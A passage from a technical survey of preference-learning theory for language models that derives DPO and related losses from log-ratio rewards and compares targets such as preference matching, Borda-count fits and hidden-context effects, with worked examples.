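The best scoring function, or critic, is T = log(P/Q). If P is the distribution of chosen responses and Q is an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses, the optimal critic is log(2R/(1 + R)). Its values in the example are 0.383, 0 and −0.629, and it never exceeds ln 2.

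The pairwise loss replaces the averages with one chosen response and one rejected response, which changes the optimum. On independent draws, the optimum is log R, which has no upper limit. The pairwise loss is therefore related to the bound but does not estimate the bound's best critic.

Their derivation of DPO from there has another weakness. It treats the critic as the reward multiplied by (1 − αβ)/β, where α is how strongly the reward reweights the reference policy. For the ordinary tilted policy, α is 1/β, so the multiplier is zero.

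*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer account, in which the two variables are a response and its label, chosen or rejected. The mutual information between them is how much the response reveals about the label on average. If both labels are equally common, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p+ and p−. In the example, it is 0.075, out of a maximum of ln 2. BCO's lowest loss is ln 4 minus twice this divergence, so the mutual-information and divergence accounts describe the same quantity.

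Xiao and colleagues show that DPO has the form of InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information. InfoNCE draws its negative samples from the reference policy, which would make the optimum log(p+/π_ref), but the DPO loss uses rejected responses instead. InfoPO uses a different bound, whose optimal critic is also log R when the negative samples are rejected responses.

The assumption of two separate models does not match the data that Lv and colleagues used. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each from various language models. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. A random one of the other three became the rejected response. The same model could therefore supply the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for another.

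This way of making pairs also changes the ratio. Suppose the four responses are independent draws from one pool, and let F be the fraction of the pool that a response outscores. The response is the best of four with probability F³, so R = 3F³/(1 − F³). If the dataset builders had drawn two responses and kept the better one as chosen, the ratio would be F/(1 − F). With the same judge and pool, the log ratio of a response at the 90th percentile exceeds that of a median response by 2.94 with the best of four and by 2.20 with simple pairs.

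Lv and colleagues propose mutual information optimisation (MIO), a loss that replaces the Donsker-Varadhan bound with one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. MIO ranked first among ten methods on five of eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but its leads over the runner-up, between 0.02 and 0.14 percentage points, are too small to mean much. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, MIO scored 40.2%, clearly above DPO's 36.5% but below KTO's 41.8%.

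They also argue that RLHF cannot give a model abilities that its reference policy lacks, because a response with zero probability keeps zero probability after reweighting. This is true of the tilted policy, but a language model's output layer usually gives every token a positive probability. No response then has a probability of exactly zero, and the theorem implies little about responses that are very unlikely.

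### Ranked responses and images

Haldar, Xing and Song extend the chosen and rejected groups to rankings of k responses. They assume that the responses are drawn independently from one source and ranked by a fixed quality score without noise. The chosen group gives more weight to high ranks and the rejected group to low ranks. They prove that the ratio never falls as quality rises, so the optimal reward preserves the order. The policy's probabilities also follow the order if β is small enough for the reward to outweigh differences in the reference policy's probabilities.

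With k = 2, the ratio becomes F/(1 − F), so the log-ratio reward depends only on a response's percentile. A response at the 90th percentile scores ln 9, or about 2.20, above a median response, however much better it is. Bradley-Terry reward differences are infinite on such data because the better response always wins. But the log-ratio reward can also fail to give an optimal policy. If quality varies continuously, the total Z in the tilted policy is the integral of (F/(1 − F))^(1/β) over F from 0 to 1, which is infinite for β of 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists.

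The team collected responses from five language models of varying ability, scored them with an existing reward model and kept only rankings with clear gaps. Using five models departs from the assumption that responses come from a single source, though a random mixture of the five would count as one. An independent model compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained base models. Qwen 1.5B won 81.2% of these comparisons when trained with the total-variation loss and 56.5% with a ranked version of DPO. Llama 8B won 55.3% and 48.6%, respectively.

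In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the team measured how well the order of the model's probabilities matched the target ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. The correlation rose from 0.031 before training to 0.093 with the KL loss, 0.104 with the Jensen-Shannon loss and 0.165 with the reverse-KL loss. All three losses have log R as their optimal reward, so the optimum cannot explain the differences. With finite data and limited training, the optimization path under each loss evidently matters more.

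Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, apply the ratio to image generators. In their model, every image x gets its own label, and the label is "preferred" with probability σ(2ωr(x)), where ω is a positive constant. The preferred images then follow a distribution proportional to π_ref σ(2ωr), and the others follow one proportional to π_ref σ(−2ωr). Dividing one by the other gives

r(x) = (1/2ω) log(p+(x)/p−(x)) + constant

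Here the log ratio recovers the true reward up to scale and a constant, because each label depends on one image alone, as when users click thumbs up or thumbs down. In a comparison, the label also depends on the other image, so the log ratio gives the log-odds of the average win rate instead. Han and colleagues acknowledge that fixed preference pairs may only approximate their two distributions.

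They also rewrite the average reward of a policy π, up to scale and an additive constant, as KL(π ‖ p−) − KL(π ‖ p+). Maximising reward therefore moves the policy towards the chosen distribution p+ and away from the rejected distribution p−.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with training pairs from the same model, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, and 0.87 on a test of legible text. A version of DPO for image generators scored 0.81 and 0.74. With pairs from other models, FlowCPO's best GenEval score was 0.70, compared with 0.68 from training only on preferred images. That simple baseline did better on several measures of general appeal, including ImageReward, where its best score was 1.12 and FlowCPO's was 1.02. These results fit the theory, because the derivation treats both chosen and rejected images as reweighted samples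 from the reference model, which is plausible only when the pairs come from that model. The comparison between the two settings is loose, however, because the same-model setting used a separately trained model for each task.

### The discriminator analogy

The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is also a classifier for two groups, since it learns to tell a generator's samples from real data. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) apply this set-up to language models in *Right in the Right Way*. Their discriminator compares human-written answers, with distribution ρ, and the current policy's answers, with distribution π. The optimal discriminator outputs ρ/(ρ + π), so its log-odds are log(ρ/π), just as the optimal classifier of preference data has log-odds log(p+/p−).

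In a GAN, one of the two groups consists of the policy's own samples, so it changes during training. As the policy approaches the human distribution, the log-odds approach zero everywhere and the reward stops favouring any response. In an ordinary preference dataset, both groups are fixed, so the ratio R stays the same however far the policy moves. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy from concentrating on the response with the highest ratio.

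Damani and colleagues also found that the function that turns the discriminator's output into a reward determines the divergence between policy and human answers. They used the discriminator's probability because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-odds are unbounded. They multiplied it by a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. On a program-repair task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Training on correctness alone led the model to rewrite programs from scratch.

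*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026) forms the two groups from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, putting above-average responses in one and below-average responses in the other. No response belongs to both, so every ratio is infinite or zero. With the usual links, the optimal policy then drops all below-average responses, and repeating the procedure moves it towards the response with the highest reward. So even a divergence whose optimum is log R produces an all-or-nothing reward when the groups do not overlap.

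### Bounding the ratio with the reference policy

Groups that do not overlap are also the normal case in preference data, where most responses appear in a single comparison. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, identify this as a cause of unstable training in an earlier method that estimates p−/p+ directly. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two groups,

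π_ref(y) = α p+(y) + (1 − α) p−(y)

and estimate p+/π_ref instead. This ratio can never exceed 1/α, so it stays finite even for a response that no annotator ever rejected.

The mixture assumption holds with α = ½ if both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. Each pair then puts one sample in the chosen group and one in the rejected group, so the average of p+ and p− is exactly π_ref. The assumption fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models.

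For α = ½, the loss that Takahashi and colleagues derive is identical term by term to the MIO loss with β = 1, although Lv and colleagues started from mutual information. Its optimal policy is p+. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, p+ is the distribution of responses obtained by sampling two and keeping the one an annotator prefers. In the running example it is (0.28, 0.33, 0.39), so C remains the most likely response. The bound on the ratio limits the improvement, since no response can become more than twice as likely as under the reference policy.

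## The ratio of target policy to reference policy

The log-odds reward and the chosen-to-rejected ratio are both derived from the comparisons. The remaining logarithm is instead derived from a target policy, π*. It is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under π* to its probability under the reference policy. This converts any target policy into a reward.

### The reward that makes a policy optimal

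For a given reward r, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the tilted policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π*. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it has no effect on which policy is optimal. In the running example with β = 1, the target policy is (0.421, 0.316, 0.263) and the reference policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the implicit rewards are 0.744, 0.051 and −0.642. Adding log Z, which is 0.642, gives the original rewards of 1.386, 0.693 and 0.

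The implicit reward is zero for responses that are equally likely under the target and reference policies, positive for those more likely under the target, and negative for those less likely. Because β log Z is also the highest value the objective can reach, the implicit reward equals the ordinary reward minus the value of the prompt, a difference known in reinforcement learning as an advantage.

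The formula works for any target policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. For example, with β = 1, the rewards −0.693, 0.981 and −1.609 make the policy (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) optimal. So a developer cannot use the log ratio alone to decide which reward is good, because they must first choose the target policy.

### Deriving the DPO loss

In DPO, the comparisons determine the target. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), and substitute the formula above for each reward:

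r(a) − r(b) = [β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z] − [β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)) + β log Z]

Z is a sum over all responses to the prompt, so it is the same number in both brackets and cancels:

P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)) )

This equation describes the unknown optimal policy. The last step puts the policy being trained, π, in its place and fits it by maximum likelihood, exactly as for a reward model:

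loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Computing it requires four log-probabilities but not Z.

Training starts with π = π_ref, so every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. At the tilted policy, the margin between A and B is 0.744 − 0.051 = 0.693, which gives A the correct 2/3 chance of beating B. The average loss over the example's 45 comparisons is then 0.591, the same minimum that a separate reward model reaches. No other policy reaches this minimum, because the comparisons fix the differences between the implicit rewards and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant added to all of them.

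Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this way of writing the reward loses no generality. Subtracting β log Z from any reward turns it into the implicit reward of some policy without changing the differences between responses to the same prompt. The proof covers what the loss can represent but doesn't establish whether DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy in practice.

The constant log Z cancels only if the loss depends on differences between rewards. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of differences to several responses per prompt, for instance by subtracting from each reward the average of the others, which also removes log Z. If training instead tried to match each implicit reward to its own target score, with targets of 1.386, 0.693 and 0 for A, B and C, the policy would have to produce them with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5,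 which is impossible because they sum to 1.9. BCO, which trains on single responses, avoids this problem with an adjustable offset.

DPO also needs the right reference policy, but developers who use public preference data often lack the model that wrote the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the chosen responses and use it as the reference. The labels then influence the target twice, through the reference and through the rewards. In the example, if both responses in each pair come from the original reference policy, the chosen responses have the distribution (0.28, 0.33, 0.39). Tilting that distribution by the same rewards gives (0.516, 0.304, 0.180), so the probability of A rises from 0.421 to 0.516 with no new evidence that people like it.

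### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. The tilted policy has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In the example, the prior odds of A against C are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Equivalently, the new log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

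To illustrate the analogy, suppose we draw responses from the reference policy and a filter accepts each one with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. With β = 1, the filter accepts A every time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. It accepts 47.5% of all draws, and the accepted responses follow the tilted policy, (0.421, 0.316, 0.263). This approach, known as control as inference, treats choosing good actions as inferring which actions were taken, given that the outcome was good.

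*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the KL-penalised objective, after shifting and rescaling, is a lower bound on the log-probability of such an event. Reinforcement learning raises this bound until the policy approximates the posterior. Filtering samples reaches the same posterior without training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes another method, in which a model imitates samples from the reference policy, each weighted by exp(r/β).

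Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers face two separate problems, choosing a target distribution and approximating it. A method can fail at either one. They add that the target need not come from a learned reward. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can give every response with a swear word probability zero and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) separates the same two problems and discusses targets that constrain the whole distribution, such as one that requires a particular gender balance among the people a model mentions.

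For such a target, the reward follows from the constraint. If the policy in the example had to produce A exactly half the time, the closest policy to the reference would be (0.5, 0.1875, 0.3125). With β = 1, a reward of ln 4 for A and 0 for the others makes this policy optimal.

Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, because it need not be the probability of anything observed. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out what must hold when the update is literally Bayesian. He assumes that the response y and a signal z have a single joint distribution, that the reference policy is the distribution of y before the signal, and that the new policy is its distribution given z. For a problem with one step, his result reduces to

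(r(y) − value of the prompt)/β = log( P(y | z) / P(y) )

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between y and z, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two occur together to how often they would by chance. In the filter, the signal z is acceptance, and the pointwise mutual information between A and acceptance is ln(1/0.475) = 0.744, which is A's implicit reward.

The posterior fixes only this difference between reward and value, so the reward is determined only up to a constant, as it is with comparisons. The joint distribution also imposes constraints that an arbitrary reward model need not satisfy. The updated policies, averaged over all possible signals, must equal the reference policy. In the filter example, rejected responses follow the distribution (0, 0.286, 0.714), and a mixture of 52.5% rejected and 47.5% accepted responses gives the reference policy,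 (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

Ordinary RLHF does not meet Ortega's strict condition with any event that actually happened. In preference data, the real event is that an annotator chose one response over another. Conditioning the reference policy on that event gives (0.28, 0.33, 0.39), with mutual informations of 0.336, 0.095 and −0.248. The tilted policy is instead the reference policy conditioned on an imaginary acceptance event, whose probabilities depend on a β that the developer picks.

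### Two readings of the same choices

The Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose between responses but does not include a policy. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) link the two in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit distribution p* over responses and picks between two of them in proportion to their probabilities under p*, which psychologists call the Luce choice rule. The fitted reward is then log p* plus a constant. In the example, p* is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), or (0.571, 0.286, 0.143).

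DPO does not recover this distribution. Under the Luce rule, its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β), a compromise between the reference policy and the annotator's preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula by training a small model on simulated choices over a one-dimensional range, with β at 1, 4 and 16.

They also consider annotators who judge only how far a response improves on the reference policy, so that a beats b with probability σ(β log(p*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(p*(b)/π_ref(b))). DPO then recovers p* exactly. In the example, the annotator's ideal policy would be (0.421, 0.316, 0.263). Both accounts predict the same win rates, so no number of comparisons between these responses can show which is correct.

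Taken literally, the second account implies that annotators would choose differently between the same two texts if a different model had written them, which is odd because annotators never see the reference probabilities. But the first account has trouble with long texts, which usually have much lower probabilities than short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. Under the Luce rule, it preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time, although it would almost never write a short sentence itself. Raising each probability to the power of one over the sentence's length reduced the figure to about 5%.

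### A target without a reference policy

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) builds a theory of preference training on a version of the Luce rule. It assumes that some ideal language model π* exists and that people's preferences follow

P(a beats b) = π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ)

The reward is then γ log π*(y) plus a constant, with no reference policy in it. A higher γ means people respond more sharply to differences in probability. With γ = 1, the example's target is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143).

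Comparisons do not determine γ, for the same reason that they do not determine the noise scale in the random-utility model. With γ = 0.5, the same win rates imply a target of (0.762, 0.190, 0.048). The paper treats γ as a setting that developers choose, usually between 0 and 1, so γ has much the same role as β.

The assumption leads to three training objectives:

- Preference maximum likelihood (PMLE) minimises −log σ(γ log(π(chosen)/π(rejected))). This is the DPO loss with the reference probabilities removed.
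- Preference distillation first fits a reward model. It then trains the policy to match the reward model's predicted win probabilities, such as 0.67, in place of labels that are either 0 or 1.
- Reverse KL also fits a reward model, then maximises the average reward plus γ times the entropy of the policy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y) and is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely.

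The paper proves that each method approaches π* as the number of comparisons n grows. For PMLE and preference distillation, with probability at least 1 − δ and averaged over prompts,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≲ (C/γ²) · ln(N/δ)/n

Here N is the number of candidate policies, which must include π*. C measures coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data include those that π* would produce. The factor 1/γ² appears because a small γ makes people's choices closer to coin flips, and each one is then less informative. For reverse KL, the bound is

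KL(π* ‖ π) ≲ ln(N/δ)/n + (C_r/γ²) · ln(M/δ)/n

where M is the number of candidate reward models and C_r is their coverage coefficient. Poor coverage now multiplies only the term for the reward model, since the policy trains on its own samples. If reward models are simpler to learn than policies, M is much smaller than N and the bound is better.

The paper overstates this result by presenting it as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. A smaller upper bound on one method's error does not prove that its error is smaller. The symbol ≲ also omits constants that grow exponentially with the range of log π, which can be very large for long texts. The 1/n rate still improves on the 1/√n rate that an earlier analysis of DPO-style losses would give in this setting.

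### Is ordinary RLHF inconsistent?

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as data grows. *Beyond RLHF* argues that RLHF is not consistent for any choice of β, the weight on the KL penalty. If β stays fixed, the reference policy still influences the trained policy, however many comparisons developers collect. If β shrinks to zero, the policy gives only the response with the highest reward. The entropy term in the reverse KL objective solves this, because it keeps the policy from collapsing when the KL penalty goes to zero.

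The effect is small in the running example. RLHF with β = 0.63 gives (0.563, 0.281, 0.156), close to the target of (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). No value of β gives the target exactly, because the reference policy favours C over B and A. The paper's simulation used randomly chosen target and reference distributions and tuned β separately for each sample size. RLHF's error levelled off above zero, while reverse KL's error kept falling.

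This result depends on the simulated annotators following the paper's assumption that people's preferences are unrelated to the reference policy. If the annotators had instead judged improvements on the reference policy, as in the alternative Dumoulin and colleagues describe, RLHF with the matching β would converge to π* and the entropy-based method would not.

With both an entropy term and a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) exp(r(y)/(β+γ)). The exponent on π_ref is below 1, which flattens the reference policy and makes responses that it rarely produced more likely. In the example, β = γ = 1 gives (0.376, 0.326, 0.298), compared with (0.302, 0.320, 0.378) for RLHF with β = 2.

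The experiments used this mixed form, although the proofs set β to zero. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the models' output with summaries written by people:

| Model | DPO | PMLE | REBEL | Preference distillation | RLHF | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 49.1% | 71.0% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 55.6% | 59.0% | 82.5% | 83.9% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

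REBEL, an existing method, fits the policy's log-ratios to a reward model with a squared loss. Each new method beat its counterpart, but usually by only one to three points, and the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.5 to 1.5, so the gain from adding entropy to RLHF is uncertain.

In general chat tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct, PMLE scored 53.2% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by a language model, compared with 44.7% for DPO. Their MT-Bench scores were almost equal, at 8.30 and 8.32. Unlike DPO, PMLE leaves the reference policy out of the margin and adds an explicit KL penalty on fresh samples. In the summarisation tests, PMLE moved less than half as far from the reference policy as DPO did. The penalty may therefore explain the higher AlpacaEval score, in which case the results support keeping the reference policy.

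### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reach the same target as *Beyond RLHF* with γ = 1 from a concern about minority opinions. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that simply maximises reward always gives the first answer. Xiao and colleagues want a policy whose odds of giving each answer match the odds that people prefer it, which they call preference matching:

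π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

RLHF does not achieve this even with a perfect reward model, because it multiplies people's odds by those of the reference policy. In the example, people prefer A to C at odds of 4 to 1, but the tilted policy produces them at only 1.6 to 1. If the reference policy almost never gives one of two answers, the trained policy will also rarely give it unless the reward difference is very large. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and they show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

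They then ask which penalty would work. Let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant, so

r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant

Preference matching requires r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Substituting this gives R + πR′ = −log π + constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and dividing by π yields

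R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect the optimum, because C₁ averages to itself and C₂/π contributes the same amount for every response. The only possible penalty is therefore −log π with a coefficient of 1, and its average is the entropy.

The method failed on real language models. After training with the entropy term alone, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, and its text was no longer readable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is. The gap was smaller for Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 for ordinary RLHF.

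Xiao and colleagues suspect that the number of possible texts is the cause. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Each nonsense string would need a reward about 216 lower than that of a good text to keep their combined weight below the good text's. A reward model that was not trained on such strings is unlikely to score them that low.

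Their remedy reintroduces the reference policy through a threshold α. A response with π_ref(y) ≥ α gets the entropy term, and any other response gets the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. Among responses that meet the threshold, the policy then matches people's preferences. The others keep a weight of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)).

A sharp threshold can make the response people like most the least likely. This happens to A in the example with α = 0.25, where only B and C qualify and the policy becomes (0.211, 0.526, 0.263).

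Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds on pairs of sampled responses as a KL divergence. The mismatch fell from 2.23 with RLHF to 1.57 with the conditional method for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The average Llama response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

The measure is a poor guide to whether a model represents minority opinions. Two texts that express the same opinion can have very different probabilities because one is longer, and a model can express two opinions equally often without giving any two particular texts similar probabilities.

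Matching is also undesirable for some questions. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but not assert it half the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

### The case for keeping the reference policy

The same 45 comparisons have now produced several targets, none of which contradicts the data.

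| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |
| Preference matching, or *Beyond RLHF* with γ = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| *Beyond RLHF*, γ = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Entropy and KL penalty, β = γ = 1 | 0.376 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Conditional matching, α = 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.526 | 0.263 |

Preference matching in effect uses a reference policy that gives every string of tokens the same probability, because maximising entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from a uniform distribution. An answer therefore gets more probability if there are more ways to phrase it. If A has ten paraphrases that people like equally well, preference matching gives each one a weight of 4, so together they receive 40/43, or 93%, of the probability. The tilted policy still gives them 42.1% in total if the reference policy divides A's original probability of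 0.2 among the ten.

Dividing by a reference policy also reduces the effect of text length, because long texts have low probabilities under both policies and the ratio cancels much of this. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the length of the text. Sun and colleagues find that, within their framework, this corresponds to using a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to length, which is not a valid probability distribution.

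The reference policy carries its own biases into the target, as Xiao and colleagues object, and evidence that the explicit penalty improves results is mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the KL penalty made a policy score higher on the reward model at the same distance from its starting point, but no higher on the true reward. Stopping training at a chosen KL distance did about as well. A policy stopped early stays near the reference policy, so the experiment is evidence against the explicit penalty, not against having a reference.

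## When preferences fit no single reward

The log-odds reward relies on the assumption that one number per response explains every comparison. The simplest violation is a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. Matching each preference requires a reward difference of ln 4, about 1.386, but the three differences must sum to zero, so no reward fits them all.

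If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the pairwise loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. The loss is then 0.693, the same as for guessing, whereas a model that predicted each pair separately would reach 0.500. With equal rewards, the tilted policy is the same as the reference policy, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so RLHF changes nothing even though every pair has a clear favourite. DPO ends at the same policy because its implicit reward also assigns one number to each response.

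Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to three people with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But consistent annotators cannot produce a cycle in which each preference has probability 80%. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.4. Some annotators must therefore be inconsistent, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different standards.

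### What the fit converges to

At the minimum of the pairwise loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predictions are also right for every pair if the Bradley-Terry model holds; otherwise, errors remain on individual pairs but cancel out across each response's comparisons. Munos and colleagues prove that, for pairs sampled from any policy, the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy's responses.

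When annotators compare all pairs equally often, it follows that the fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate, or Borda count. Suppose the fit gave a no more reward than b, although a wins more often on average. The model would then predict that a beats each other response no more often than b does, and that a beats b at most half the time. Its predicted average for a could not exceed its prediction for b, which contradicts the matching condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result, which still holds if the loss includes a squared penalty on the rewards. (The logarithm of the chosen-to-rejected ratio gives the same ranking, since it is the log-odds of the average win rate.)

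The ranking can change when the mix of compared pairs changes. If annotators in the cycle compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 0.244, −0.244 and 0. A comes first because annotators more often see it against the opponent it usually beats. Doubling the comparisons of B with C would put B first. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, some change in the sampling distribution changes the fitted rewards, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

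### Two groups of annotators

A single reward can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators always rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% always rank A last and prefer B to C 75% of the time. Overall, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last two figures would imply that B usually beats A, which contradicts the first.

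| Pair | Actual win rate of the first response | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 46.4% |
| A and C | 60% | 73.6% |
| B and C | 90% | 76.4% |

The fitted rewards for A, B and C are 1.027, 1.173 and 0. B ranks above A because its average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%, even though a majority prefers A to each alternative. Each response's errors must cancel across its two comparisons, so all three fitted win rates are off by the same 13.6 percentage points. With β = 1, the tilted policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.275, 0.478 and 0.247.

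The order of A and B depends on C, which few people like. Without C, A's reward would exceed B's by ln 1.5, or 0.405. Annotators could also reverse the ranking by comparing A with B more than 1.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

B may still be the better answer, since nobody in the larger group ranks it last and most of the smaller group ranks it first. That depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct the same three win rates from numerical utilities. The 60% group values A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2, and everyone else values A at 0. The average utilities of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2, so the fit does not pick A, which has the highest average. But if the larger group valued A at 3.1 instead of 10, A's average would be the lowest of the three. Every comparison would still come out the same, so no method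 that uses only comparisons can tell these two populations apart.

They call the annotator's group an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give this information low scores, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it. The Borda count averages a response's percentile in each person's ranking, so a large benefit to a few people can count for less than a mild annoyance to many.

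If hidden context acts like independent, identically distributed noise on every response, the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility, under mild conditions on the noise. Under the Borda count, annotators also have a reason to lie. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, because otherwise a reward model could use the prompt to predict which criterion applied. This made the conflict sharper than in the original data. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training.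 The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on helpfulness labels, 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. Developers can then score a response by its worst 1% of outcomes, which penalises responses that people disagree about. In the better of two versions, this reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring by the average of the distribution instead gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary reward model's, so the benefit depended on the cautious scoring.

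### Irrelevant alternatives

When annotators choose the best of several responses, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry makes the probability of choosing response y proportional to exp(r(y)). This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are in the set.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because different responses can mean the same thing. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, the answers "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at one half, but under IIA each of the three answers would get a third.

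The error can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and annotators pick the best of three responses, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular responses each win 30% of the time and the less popular one wins 40%, so the fitted reward is higher for the less popular response by ln(4/3), or about 0.288. If annotators compared just one response of each kind, the popular one would win 60% of the time and get the higher reward.

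More generally, the popular kind gets too low a reward when people choose it less often than its share of the places in mixed sets. With pairs, that share is always one half. With sets of four from a reference policy that produces the popular kind 80% of the time, it is 66%, so a 60% majority is too small. In simulations of this case, both RLHF and DPO ended up producing the unpopular kind almost every time as the dataset grew. (The relative weight of the KL penalty also shrank with the size of the dataset, so the penalty could not hold the policy back.)

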